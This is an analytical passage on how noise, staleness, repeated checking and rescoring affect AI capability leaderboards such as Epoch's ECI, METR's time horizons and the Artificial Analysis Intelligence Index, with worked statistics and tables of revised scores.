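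The top ECI scores in Epoch's September data were close together. Claude Fable 5 had 162.48, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.71, Claude Opus 5 161.59 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.06. If these four models were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.0 points too high on average, or seven weeks of progress. Shared errors reduce this overstatement, because an error common to all four scores does not affect which one is highest. If half the squared error were shared, the expected overstatement would be 1.4 points.

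An overstated record also hides later progress. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out the month after Claude Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, so neither set a record, although either could be better than Fable 5. The frontier then appears to stand still until a new system exceeds the old leader's inflated score.

Frequent updating makes the problem somewhat worse, because each extra model variant or reasoning setting is another chance at a lucky score. Epoch's fit does little to counter this, because it starts by assuming that a very high capability is as plausible as a middling one, so it does not pull unusually high scores back towards the rest. A publisher could correct the bias by retesting the leader on tasks that did not count towards its ranking.

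Luck cannot explain the whole rise, even though a series of records can only go up. The best of 200 equally capable systems would score about 5.4 points above their true level on average, far less than the observed rise of 26 points. Luck affects the slope even less, because if every record is too high by the same two points, the line moves up without becoming steeper. The slope is too high only if the overstatement grows over time, for example because more companies compete near the top.

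### How quickly a score goes stale

Measurement error argues for patience, and staleness argues for haste. A simple model puts both on one scale. Suppose a publisher scores the best available system at each update, the frontier rises steadily by r points a year, and the update interval is T years. A reader who consults the ranking at a random moment sees a frontier that lags by anything from zero to rT points, and the average squared lag is (rT)²/3. Adding the squared measurement error gives the reader's typical error:

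√(σ² + (rT)²/3)

With σ = 1.95 and r = 14, the typical error is 2.0 points for weekly updates, 2.1 for monthly, 2.8 for quarterly, 4.5 for half-yearly and 8.3 for yearly. Moving from yearly to quarterly updates cuts the error by about two thirds, moving from quarterly to monthly cuts the remaining error by 25%, and moving from monthly to weekly cuts what is left by only 5%.

The two sources of error are equal when T = σ√3/r, which here is 0.24 years, or about three months. More accurate scores and faster progress both justify more frequent updates. Halving σ, for example, would shorten T to about six weeks.

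The model leaves out three things. The frontier moves in jumps, so an update the day after a major release is far more useful than one the day before. Testing takes time, which adds to the lag however short the interval. A reader who knows the trend can add a little over a point to the last score for each month since the update, which removes much of the average lag but does not show which system now leads.

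Scores can also go stale when no new system appears, because the work that people give to a system changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this by keeping the models fixed and sorting test questions by date. They used 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and reports of software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models, six of them also in a "thinking" mode, for a total of 19 configurations. They then used each configuration's scores on material from earlier periods to predict its score on the next period.

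The usual practice of averaging all past results did worst. The table shows the average error of each forecast, in percentage points of the test score.

| Forecast | One year ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of the latest score and the previous forecast, so older scores gradually count for less. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecasting model for time series. With yearly data, using the latest score as the forecast was nearly as good as any other method. With monthly data, smoothing was clearly better, probably because a single month has fewer questions, which makes its score noisier.

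A better forecast did not always lead to a better choice of model. Using only the latest month cut the average error by 20% compared with using the long-run average, but it picked the best model less often. Thomas and colleagues traced this to shared errors. If one month's questions are unusually easy, every model's score rises and the order stays the same. Once they removed the part of the error common to all 19 competitors, the latest month's advantage fell from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2's advantage fell from 38% to 23%, and Chronos-2 did improve the choice of model. A publisher that cares about the ranking should judge an updating rule by the order it produces, because a rule can track the general level of scores well and still add noise to the order.

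Averaging past scores can keep an overtaken model ranked first for a long time. Suppose model A beats model B by five points in each of eight periods, and B then beats A by three points in every later period. A keeps the higher average until B has been ahead for 14 periods. Something similar happened on a dataset in which models assign scientific papers to one of 172 subject categories from the title alone. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the highest historical average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in 10 of them.

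That was the worst case in the study, and it is a reconstruction, since both models are recent and nobody had to choose between them in each of those 11 years. The usual loss was smaller but still worth avoiding. With yearly data, the methods that accounted for time roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two percentage points of accuracy.

The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. Across 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, using the latest month's score to predict the next month's gave an average error of 8.5 points, against 15.5 for the average of all earlier months. The latest month's error was still 39% smaller when the comparison used only problems published after each model's training data ended. This restriction matters because models may have seen some older problems in training, which could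 make old scores misleading for a separate reason. The results are good evidence for showing recent scores separately on benchmarks that collect new questions over time.

### Checking a ranking again and again

Each update adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a publisher compares them on fresh data at each update with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm in k updates is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 19% for four updates, 46% for twelve and 93% for 52. A leaderboard also compares many pairs at once. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, a single update would produce about two false alarms on average.

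False claims accumulate more slowly when each update adds data to a growing total, because successive results then resemble one another, but the accumulation is still substantial. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% to simulated leaderboards. The test corrected for the number of pairs but not for the number of looks. Over 100 looks, it produced at least one false claim in 21% to 30% of the leaderboards.

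The publisher can divide the permitted error among the looks. With weekly updates over a year, each test would get 5%/52, or about 0.1%. The required difference would rise from 1.96 to 3.3 standard errors, or from 5.4 to 9.1 points for two independent ECI scores. This keeps the total error within 5%, but it is stricter than necessary, and the publisher must decide in advance how many times to look.

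An e-process avoids that decision. It is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often anyone checks it, and it works like a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic believes that system A is no better than system B. The publisher starts with one unit of money and bets half of what it has on A at each question. If A succeeds and B fails, the publisher's money grows by half. If B succeeds and A fails, the publisher loses half of it, and if they tie, nothing changes. When the two systems are equally likely to win a question, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the publisher cannot expect to make money.

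The publisher declares A better when it has at least 20 units. If the sceptic is right, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the publisher stops betting as soon as it reaches 20. Its average final holding can be no more than the one unit it started with. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed one. This limit holds for any number of bets, so the publisher can check its total after every question and stop when it likes. Eight wins in a row give 1.5⁸ = 25.6 units, which is enough, but nine wins and one loss give only 19.2.

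### Rankings that allow for repeated checks

Gao and colleagues adapted this idea to leaderboards that run every model on the same benchmark again and again. A single run leaves some uncertainty because models choose their words partly at random, and because some benchmarks use another model as a judge. The method goes through these steps after each complete run:

1. It groups the questions into blocks. Answers within one conversation may affect each other, so they go in the same block, while unrelated questions each form their own.
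2. It computes A's average lead over B in each block and rescales it so that 0.5 is a tie.
3. It bets on every block in proportion to the number of questions in it.
4. It multiplies the running evidence by the result of the bets, using several sizes of bet and averaging over them.
5. It raises the threshold for declaring a winner to allow for the number of comparisons.

The proportional bets in the third step matter because A can be better on some questions and worse on others. If A leads by ten points on one half of a benchmark and trails by ten on the other, the two systems are equal overall. But a publisher that bet only on the first half would accumulate winnings and wrongly declare A better. Gao and colleagues prove that, among fixed non-negative bets on the blocks, only proportional ones rule out this bias for every pattern of strengths.

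The multiplier in the fourth step is:

exp(Σ[λ(Y − 0.5) − ψ(λ)(Y − Ŷ)²]), where ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ

The sum runs over the blocks. Y is the rescaled lead in a block, Ŷ is a forecast of it from earlier runs, and λ is the size of the bet. The first term increases with A's lead, and the second subtracts a penalty when results are hard to predict. Suppose there are 100 equal blocks, λ is 0.5, and A has a rescaled lead of 0.6 in each. If the forecasts are off by 0.02, one run multiplies the evidence by about 150. If they are off by 0.4, one run multiplies it by only about 7. Systems with stable results therefore need fewer runs.

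For the fifth step, ten models give 90 possible claims of the form "A is better than B". A claim succeeds if its evidence reaches 20 plus the combined shortfall of all claims still below 20. If one claim has strong evidence and the other 89 have almost none, the strong one needs about 1,800. Once 41 claims have passed 20, the requirement drops to about 1,000. This rule keeps the chance of ever making a false claim, across all pairs and all runs, at or below 5%.

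In the simulations, ten artificial models formed five equal pairs, so the correct answer was known. The method made no false claims in 500 repetitions of any of the four settings. Avoiding false claims took extra runs. In the simplest setting, the method needed 24 runs on average to identify the four best models, while the standard test that ignores repeated looks needed 10.

Gao and colleagues then ran ten small open models 20 times on each of four real benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the order from a single run differed from the 20-run order in 9 of the 20 runs. All the reversals were among Gemma-4-E4B, Llama-3.1-8B and MiMo-7B, which scored between 72% and 74%. The method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, but the order of these three remained unresolved after all 20. A publisher could have saved money by re-running only these three, since more runs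 of the other models would have added little.

A settled difference may still be too small to matter. Granite-4.1-8B averaged 91.4% and Phi-4 90.7%, and the method ranked Granite higher. When Gao and colleagues required a lead of more than one percentage point, the method no longer ranked Granite above Phi-4. Setting such a margin in advance would keep a frequently updated leaderboard from showing a new leader because of a trivial gap.

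The method's speed on GSM8K depends on treating each question as independent of the others within a run. That is reasonable when a model answers every question in a separate session, but different random seeds do not guarantee independence if the runs share stored answers or a judge. Without this assumption, the method must treat the whole benchmark as one block, and it settled only 24 of the 45 pairs after 100 runs.

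Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only random variation between repeated runs on a fixed benchmark, not the choice of questions. A publisher could become almost certain that A beats B on GSM8K and still be wrong about which is better at mathematics.

Changes to a test need separate treatment. When a publisher adds questions, Gao and colleagues reset the evidence to one, start again with new runs, and divide the 5% among the versions. In a simulation where the benchmark grew from 40 questions to 70 and then 100, this method lost ground after each reset but later overtook a leaderboard that kept the original 40, because the larger benchmark supplied more evidence per run.

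Adding a model is easier, because the publisher can test the new model, compare it with the stored results of the others, and keep all earlier claims. Each addition uses up part of the 5%, and the publisher must set the shares in advance. If it does not know how many models it will add, it could keep half of the 5% for the initial ranking and give each addition half of the previous share. The basic threshold would then start at 40 and double with each addition, reaching 40,960 at the tenth. Because evidence multiplies from run to run, each doubling requires only the same extra amount of data. The guarantee also requires that the decision to add a model does not depend on the results, which holds if the publisher adds models because developers have released them.

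## What happens when the same systems are scored twice

How often to update scores depends on how large their errors are, and revisions give direct evidence of the size of those errors. When an organisation scores a released system a second time, the system is normally unchanged, so any difference between the two scores comes from the measurement. METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis (a company that tests and ranks AI models) have all revised their scores substantially since late 2025.

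A simple equation helps to separate the effects of a revision:

new score = a + b × old score + e

Here a is a shift common to every system, b stretches or compresses the distances between systems, and e is what remains for each system. A change in a alone moves all the scores together, so the order and the rate of progress stay the same. If b is above 1, progress looks faster because newer systems usually score higher, but the order still doesn't change. Two systems can swap places only if their values of e differ by more than the gap between them.

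### METR's new task set

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving only 102 unchanged. METR says it mostly removed or revised tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes or flaws that a system could easily exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

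METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems. It left out some that their developers had withdrawn, some early ones that could not use its tools without major changes, and some that had been far from the frontier when they came out. It published both the old and new 50% time horizons for these seven:

| System | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
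| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but the new time horizons are further apart. Time horizons grow by doubling, so the equation above applies to their logarithms, and a line fitted to these seven systems gives b = 1.26. Progress since 2023 should therefore look about 26% faster. In METR's own trend lines, which include more systems, re-scoring shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, also a factor of 1.26.

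OpenAI released the later GPT-4 in the table 640 days before GPT-5. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 for GPT-5, which is 4.0 doublings, or one every 159 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days. Re-scoring lowered GPT-4's horizon by 1.2 doublings and raised GPT-5's by 0.6, and both changes made the line steeper because GPT-4 is at the start of the period and GPT-5 is at the end.

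The difference matters for forecasts because a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 4.6 in a year, while one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. For a trend starting in 2024, re-scoring shortened the doubling time from 109 days to 89.

Over the whole period from 2019, however, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR kept the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when calculating it. The GPT-4 models are closer to the middle of this longer trend, so their lower scores barely changed its slope and mainly made a straight line fit the points slightly less well. A revision of the same size can therefore change a three-year trend a lot while barely affecting a six-year one.

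The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old uncertainty interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets share many tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The faster trend since 2023 therefore partly reflects which tasks METR had available.

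The larger set made the strongest systems' scores more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

When only some systems are re-scored, it is easy to compare old scores with new ones by mistake. On the old tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and GPT-5 had 138. METR's January results gave a new horizon for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A reader who took the latest figure for each would have put GPT-5, at 214 minutes, ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model that had beaten it on the old tasks.

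### Changing the software but not the tasks

METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from Vivaria, which it had developed itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran five systems on the old tasks with both programs, and did the same with three of them on the new tasks. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes.

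| System | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

The 29% rise in o3's horizon appears to have come from the new tasks. With Vivaria, the new tasks raised it from 94 minutes to 116, and changing the software then added only three minutes. The software change cannot explain the 35% fall in the March 2023 GPT-4's horizon either, because METR tested that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

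On the old tasks, results differed more between the two programs, but neither program consistently gave higher ones. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer with Inspect, but its task scores did not differ significantly. A change of a third in a single system's horizon could therefore be due to chance, even when the tasks are the same. The five systems still ranked in the same order with both programs.

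### Correcting the curve

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was in the calculation of h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the slope of the curve. METR had been choosing the values that maximised:

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve predicts the recorded successes and failures. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves, a technique called regularisation, and C sets how much weight the data get relative to that penalty. METR has raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

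A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong systems and shortens those of weak ones. Suppose a strong system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If its slope is 1, the curve reaches 50% at eight hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.8, the curve reaches 50% at 11.3 hours. For a weak system that succeeds on 20% of two-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 30 minutes to 21.

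The penalty had therefore been stretching the scale, and removing it undid this. The effect on the trend was probably small. If the correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by the full 20%, from 15 hours to 12, and left the March 2023 GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, the average doubling time between the two systems would rise from 132 days to 138. That 6-day change is much smaller than the 34-day change in January.

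The correction generally raised 80% time horizons, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops. For recent systems, it raised the 80% horizons while lowering the 50% horizons.

### How other choices affect the strongest system

METR then tested other choices in its method, mainly on Opus 4.6, whose score depends most on them because few tasks are long enough to challenge the model.

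| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 hours |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours |
| Same slope for every system | about 8.4 hours |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, allowing for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

There is a good case for giving every system the same slope. METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. Other curves METR tried let even a very strong system fail some easy tasks, or reduced the influence of individual surprising results. Across all reasonable methods, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor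 of two, even more than its 50% horizon.

METR also calculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks, in case systems had seen them in training. For most systems, this changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, mostly because of a few AI research tasks from RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% on each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the improvement is real. If so, leaving out the public tasks does not give a better estimate of the horizon, but it shows how much four tasks out of 228 can affect it.

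Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. When METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks, it estimated that 80% of individual attempts took between about a third and three times the task's true length. For lengths that researchers had guessed, the range was about a quarter to four times. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, because a large overestimate can put a task at the top of the list, and this makes the strongest systems' horizons too long.

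To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recalculated the horizons, and extended the pattern backwards to guess what the horizons would be with no error. For Opus 4.6, this implied a 36% reduction with the standard curve, from 12 hours to 7.6. The method is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. In METR's simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%.

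Allowing for these errors in task length also made the choice of curve matter less. Four curves that had given horizons of about 8.4 to 12 hours gave 6.8 to 7.9 hours after the adjustment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the curves respond to badly measured task lengths.

All of the alternatives in the table shorten the horizon, and most affect earlier systems much less, so they would make recent progress look slower. A reduction from 12 hours to 7.6 hours removes about 0.65 of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at the January rate. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

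### Vintages of the Epoch Capabilities Index

In Epoch AI's joint fit, new results can change an old system's ECI by changing the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Suppose a system scores 40% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The ECI formula implies a capability of 145.9. If results from new systems lead Epoch to lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 148, the same score implies 143.9. If the system has results on five equally informative benchmarks and only this difficulty estimate changes, its ECI falls by about 0.4 points.

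Two of Epoch's published datasets show how large these changes are. Epoch AI used one to analyse systems released up to December 2025 and downloaded the other on 1 September 2026. The comparison below uses the 20 highest-scoring systems in the earlier dataset, eight of which appear in the table. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, but the others can change.

| System | ECI, late 2025 | ECI, September 2026 | Change | Place among the 20 |
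|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 | 1st to 2nd |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 151.73 | −1.15 | 2nd to 3rd |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 | 3rd to 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 149.97 | +0.04 | 7th to 6th |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 | 8th to 8th |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.27 | 143.82 | −1.45 | 13th to 20th |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.59 | 146.47 | +1.88 | 18th to 12th |
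| GPT-5 mini | 144.19 | 145.91 | +1.72 | 19th to 15th |

The 19 systems whose scores could change moved by 0.84 points on average, equivalent to about three weeks of progress at the frontier. Only three of the 20 kept the same rank, although the top 11 in the earlier dataset were still the top 11 in September. The other nine originally scored within 2.2 points of one another, so a change of one or two points could move a system several places.

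The revision also changed which system would have held the record. In the earlier dataset, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 by almost two points, so the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 did not set a new record. In the September dataset, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point. A history of record-holders therefore needs to include the date of the scores as well as the systems' release dates.

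These changes are much smaller than the uncertainty intervals. GPT-5.2's interval in the earlier dataset ran from 148.95 to 156.95, about four points on either side of its score. The two datasets share many of the same benchmark results, and therefore many of the same errors. The small changes show that the scores are stable as new data arrive, not that they are accurate to within a point. The intervals narrowed, and by September GPT-5.2's was less than half as wide.

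The average understates how much the distances between systems' scores changed. The gap between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 17.6 points to 16.4, so the average rate of progress between their releases fell from 14.8 points a year to 13.9. Scores changed the most for weak models far below Epoch's two fixed points. Meta's LLaMA-7B rose by 4.5 points and Cerebras-GPT-13B by 9.4. Trends that start with weak early models are therefore less stable than trends among recent models.

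The scores of small models from strong developers can drift in the same direction for some time. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano an ECI of 138.81 in an early version of its dataset, 139.77 in the late 2025 version and 141.11 by September 2026. OpenAI had released the model before the first of these scores, yet its ECI rose by 2.3 points, equivalent to two months of frontier progress.

Recent revisions have changed the leading systems' scores by similar amounts. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. Allowing for rounding in the June figures, both scores had risen by between one and just over two points, and the lead was still about one point. Someone comparing Fable 5's June score with a new system's September score would have counted this shared rise as progress.

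Some expansions of the data change the order only slightly. For its analysis of the earlier dataset, Epoch added systems from before 2023, some with only three benchmark scores, and refitted the whole index. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, falling from 97th to 102nd, and all but two systems moved at most one place. Scores from old, weak systems provide little information about the difficulty of the hard benchmarks that separate new ones.

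The fitting method has changed as well. Epoch first fitted the index by least squares, which finds the one set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data, a procedure called bootstrapping, to get an interval. Epoch now describes a Bayesian fit, which averages over plausible values instead of choosing one set.

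The two methods can give different scores for the same data. Suppose that a system's most plausible capability is 160, but that 158 and 166 are each half as plausible. Least squares gives the most plausible value, 160, while a Bayesian fit gives the average, 161. Uncertainty is likely to be lopsided in this way for a system close to the maximum on most of its benchmarks, because high scores rule out low capabilities better than they rule out very high ones. Switching from least squares to a Bayesian fit could therefore raise the scores of frontier systems without any new results.

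Epoch's analysis of the September data used 500 bootstrap samples, which suggests that those scores still came from the older method. If so, the changes in the table above come from new systems, results and benchmarks. Running both methods on the same frozen dataset would show how much the new method changes the scores.

### New versions of the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes more abruptly. It is a weighted average of a model's results on a set of tests, scaled from 0 to 100. Unlike Epoch, Artificial Analysis does not estimate each test's difficulty, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers the scores directly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index that began in 2026, four of them in September.

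The table shows how three sets of changes affected systems' existing scores. The version 3.0 scores come from AIgazine. The version 4.0 scores come from The Decoder's report on that version's release, except the June scores, which come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The later scores come from Artificial Analysis.

| Versions | System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 (January 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
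| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 (July to September 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

In January, Artificial Analysis removed three well-known tests and added harder ones. The three leading models' scores fell by 21 to 25 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from three points behind Gemini 3 Pro to one point ahead.

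The June version widened some gaps between models and changed the order of others. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests in which a model carries out a job with tools. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from about four points to ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from more than two points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to two points ahead. A company using the scores to choose between those two would have made the opposite choice nine days later, although neither model had changed. The new ranking is a better guide for a company that wants to automate long jobs, but not necessarily for one that wants answers to short questions.

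Changing mainly the marking had a smaller effect. In August, Artificial Analysis began using a newer language model to mark three tests, and updated both the tasks and the marking of another. Most systems moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. In July, Artificial Analysis had scored the leading three companies' best models at 60, 59 and 57, so a 2.7-point change would be enough to alter the order even near the top.

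Artificial Analysis measured the same advance differently under two versions of its scoring in September. On 4 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 9 September, under the next version, it put the gain at six points and had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first.

Two measures with 15% of the index's weight account for about four of the six points in that gain. One is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of computer tasks worth 10% of the index. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on it, which adds 1.9 points to the difference. The other, worth 5%, is how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it could admit that it doesn't know. Astra's rate of such errors was 51%, against 92% for Sol, which adds about two points. If Artificial Analysis had halved the weight of these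 two measures and moved the other half to tests on which the models were equal, the gain would have been only about four points.

Headline scores cannot be used to measure the rate of progress across different versions of the tests. The leading models scored 73 points at the end of 2025 and 50 in January. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 65, and about a week later the top score was 53. The scores fell because the tests became harder, not because the models became worse.

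Scores from versions 4.1 and 4.3 can be connected through a system scored in both, but the adjustment depends on which system is used. Fable 5 lost 10 points between the two versions and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12, which suggests adding 10 or 12 points to later scores. The connected series would therefore be uncertain by at least two points, even before allowing for error in either version. Using many systems would reduce the influence of any one of them, but it would not show how much to stretch the scale.

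Sometimes few systems have been scored twice. Sebastian Raschka keeps a public gallery of model designs and copies the index scores into it. Raschka (2026) found that 87 of his 110 entries had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November, soon after version 5.0 came out, but only 15 had a total score under the new version. He therefore stores the scores for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately, dates each copy, and leaves a gap where a model has no new score. This is less convenient than a single complete ranking, but it avoids comparing scores from different tests.

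Artificial Analysis tries to limit unnecessary changes to its index scores. One of its tests compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into ratings, which can shift whenever a new model joins. The index uses each model's rating from the day that model was added, so later additions do not change the model's total. The company also said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases. Delaying the updates made new models easier to compare with old ones, but it meant ranking the new models partly on GPQA Diamond, which the company then removed because it was saturated.

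### Which revisions change ranks, and which change slopes

New tests are the most likely to change ranks, because they suit some systems better than others, but they mostly reorder systems with similar scores. METR's new tasks left all seven published systems in the same order because most of their scores were far apart. The additions to Epoch's data rearranged the middle of a list in which many systems were within a point of their neighbours.

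A trend's slope changes most when a revision affects strong and weak systems differently, even if their order stays the same. New tasks can do this, as METR's did, and so can a change in the shape of a curve. The change in slope also depends on the length of the trend, so a publisher that revises its scores should recalculate any recent rate of progress before comparing it with an older one.

Some revisions have little or no effect on the ranking of systems or the estimated pace of progress. Epoch says it may one day choose new fixed points for the ECI, which could change every system's score but not the order of the systems or the ratio between recent and earlier rates of progress. Epoch also once corrected how it joined two straight lines in an analysis of the index. The correction moved the estimated rates by about 0.1 points a year and the date at which the lines met by one day.

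A publisher can find out which kind of revision it has made without re-testing every system. It needs to re-score some systems with similar scores, to see whether their order changes, and some with very different scores, to see whether the scale has stretched. The second group should include older systems as well as leading ones. If METR had re-tested only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, it would have seen both horizons rise and missed the fall in GPT-4's, which accounted for much of the decrease in the doubling time.

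## What weekly and monthly leaderboards reveal

Some leaderboards update their rankings every week or every day because new test material keeps arriving, whether or not anyone has released a new system. When the systems stay the same, these updates show how much a ranking can move because of new data, a changed calculation or chance.

### Four weeks, four leaders

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a leaderboard of this kind for forecasting models, which predict the next values in a series of numbers, such as a river's flow or the price of Bitcoin. Each model makes its forecast before the outcome exists, so the answer cannot have been in its training data. The twelve models tested were eight large pretrained models, kept unchanged during the test, and four classical statistical methods.

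The weekly ranking used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a forecast that assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. A model scores badly if its forecasts are far off, much too confident or much too vague. Wen and colleagues published four consecutive weekly rankings, for weeks 27 to 30 of 2026 (late June to late July). Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each led one.

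The models were the same every week, so the changes of leader could reflect differences in the data but not progress. In June, TimesFM-2.5 had the best CRPS of the twelve models on water levels in San Francisco and the worst on the flow of the Potomac River, so a week that happens to suit a model can lift it several places. The June results used only ten datasets, because seven others had gaps. A model that goes from last to first on one of the ten improves its average rank by 1.1 places.

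Chance could also explain the changes. If the four leaders were equally good and each week's luck was independent, four weeks would produce four different leaders 9% of the time and at least three different leaders 66% of the time. The same model would lead all four weeks less than 2% of the time. Wen and colleagues take the changes as evidence that performance changes with the incoming data, but they report no uncertainty intervals for the weekly ranks. A repeated pattern, such as one model doing well whenever the weather is stormy, would be better evidence.

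Wen and colleagues are more careful with their cumulative ranking, which compares two models only if both have forecast at least 30 of the same outcomes, from at least five datasets and over at least seven days. In the latest snapshot, Chronos-2 won 67.1% of its comparisons and TiRex 66.8%. With the minimum of 30 independent comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, about 30 times the gap between the two models. The ranking uses more data than this minimum, but Wen and colleagues warn that it does not establish statistical significance.

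Over the whole of June, Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank on CRPS, while the four models that led the next four rankings were fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth. A few weeks of new data seem unlikely to change the order of unchanged models this much, so the calculation may have changed. Wen and colleagues describe two ways to treat a model that gives a single forecast with no range. One counts the forecast as completely certain, and the other adds a range based on the model's past errors. Switching between them would change the CRPS of such models, although Wen and colleagues do not report a switch.

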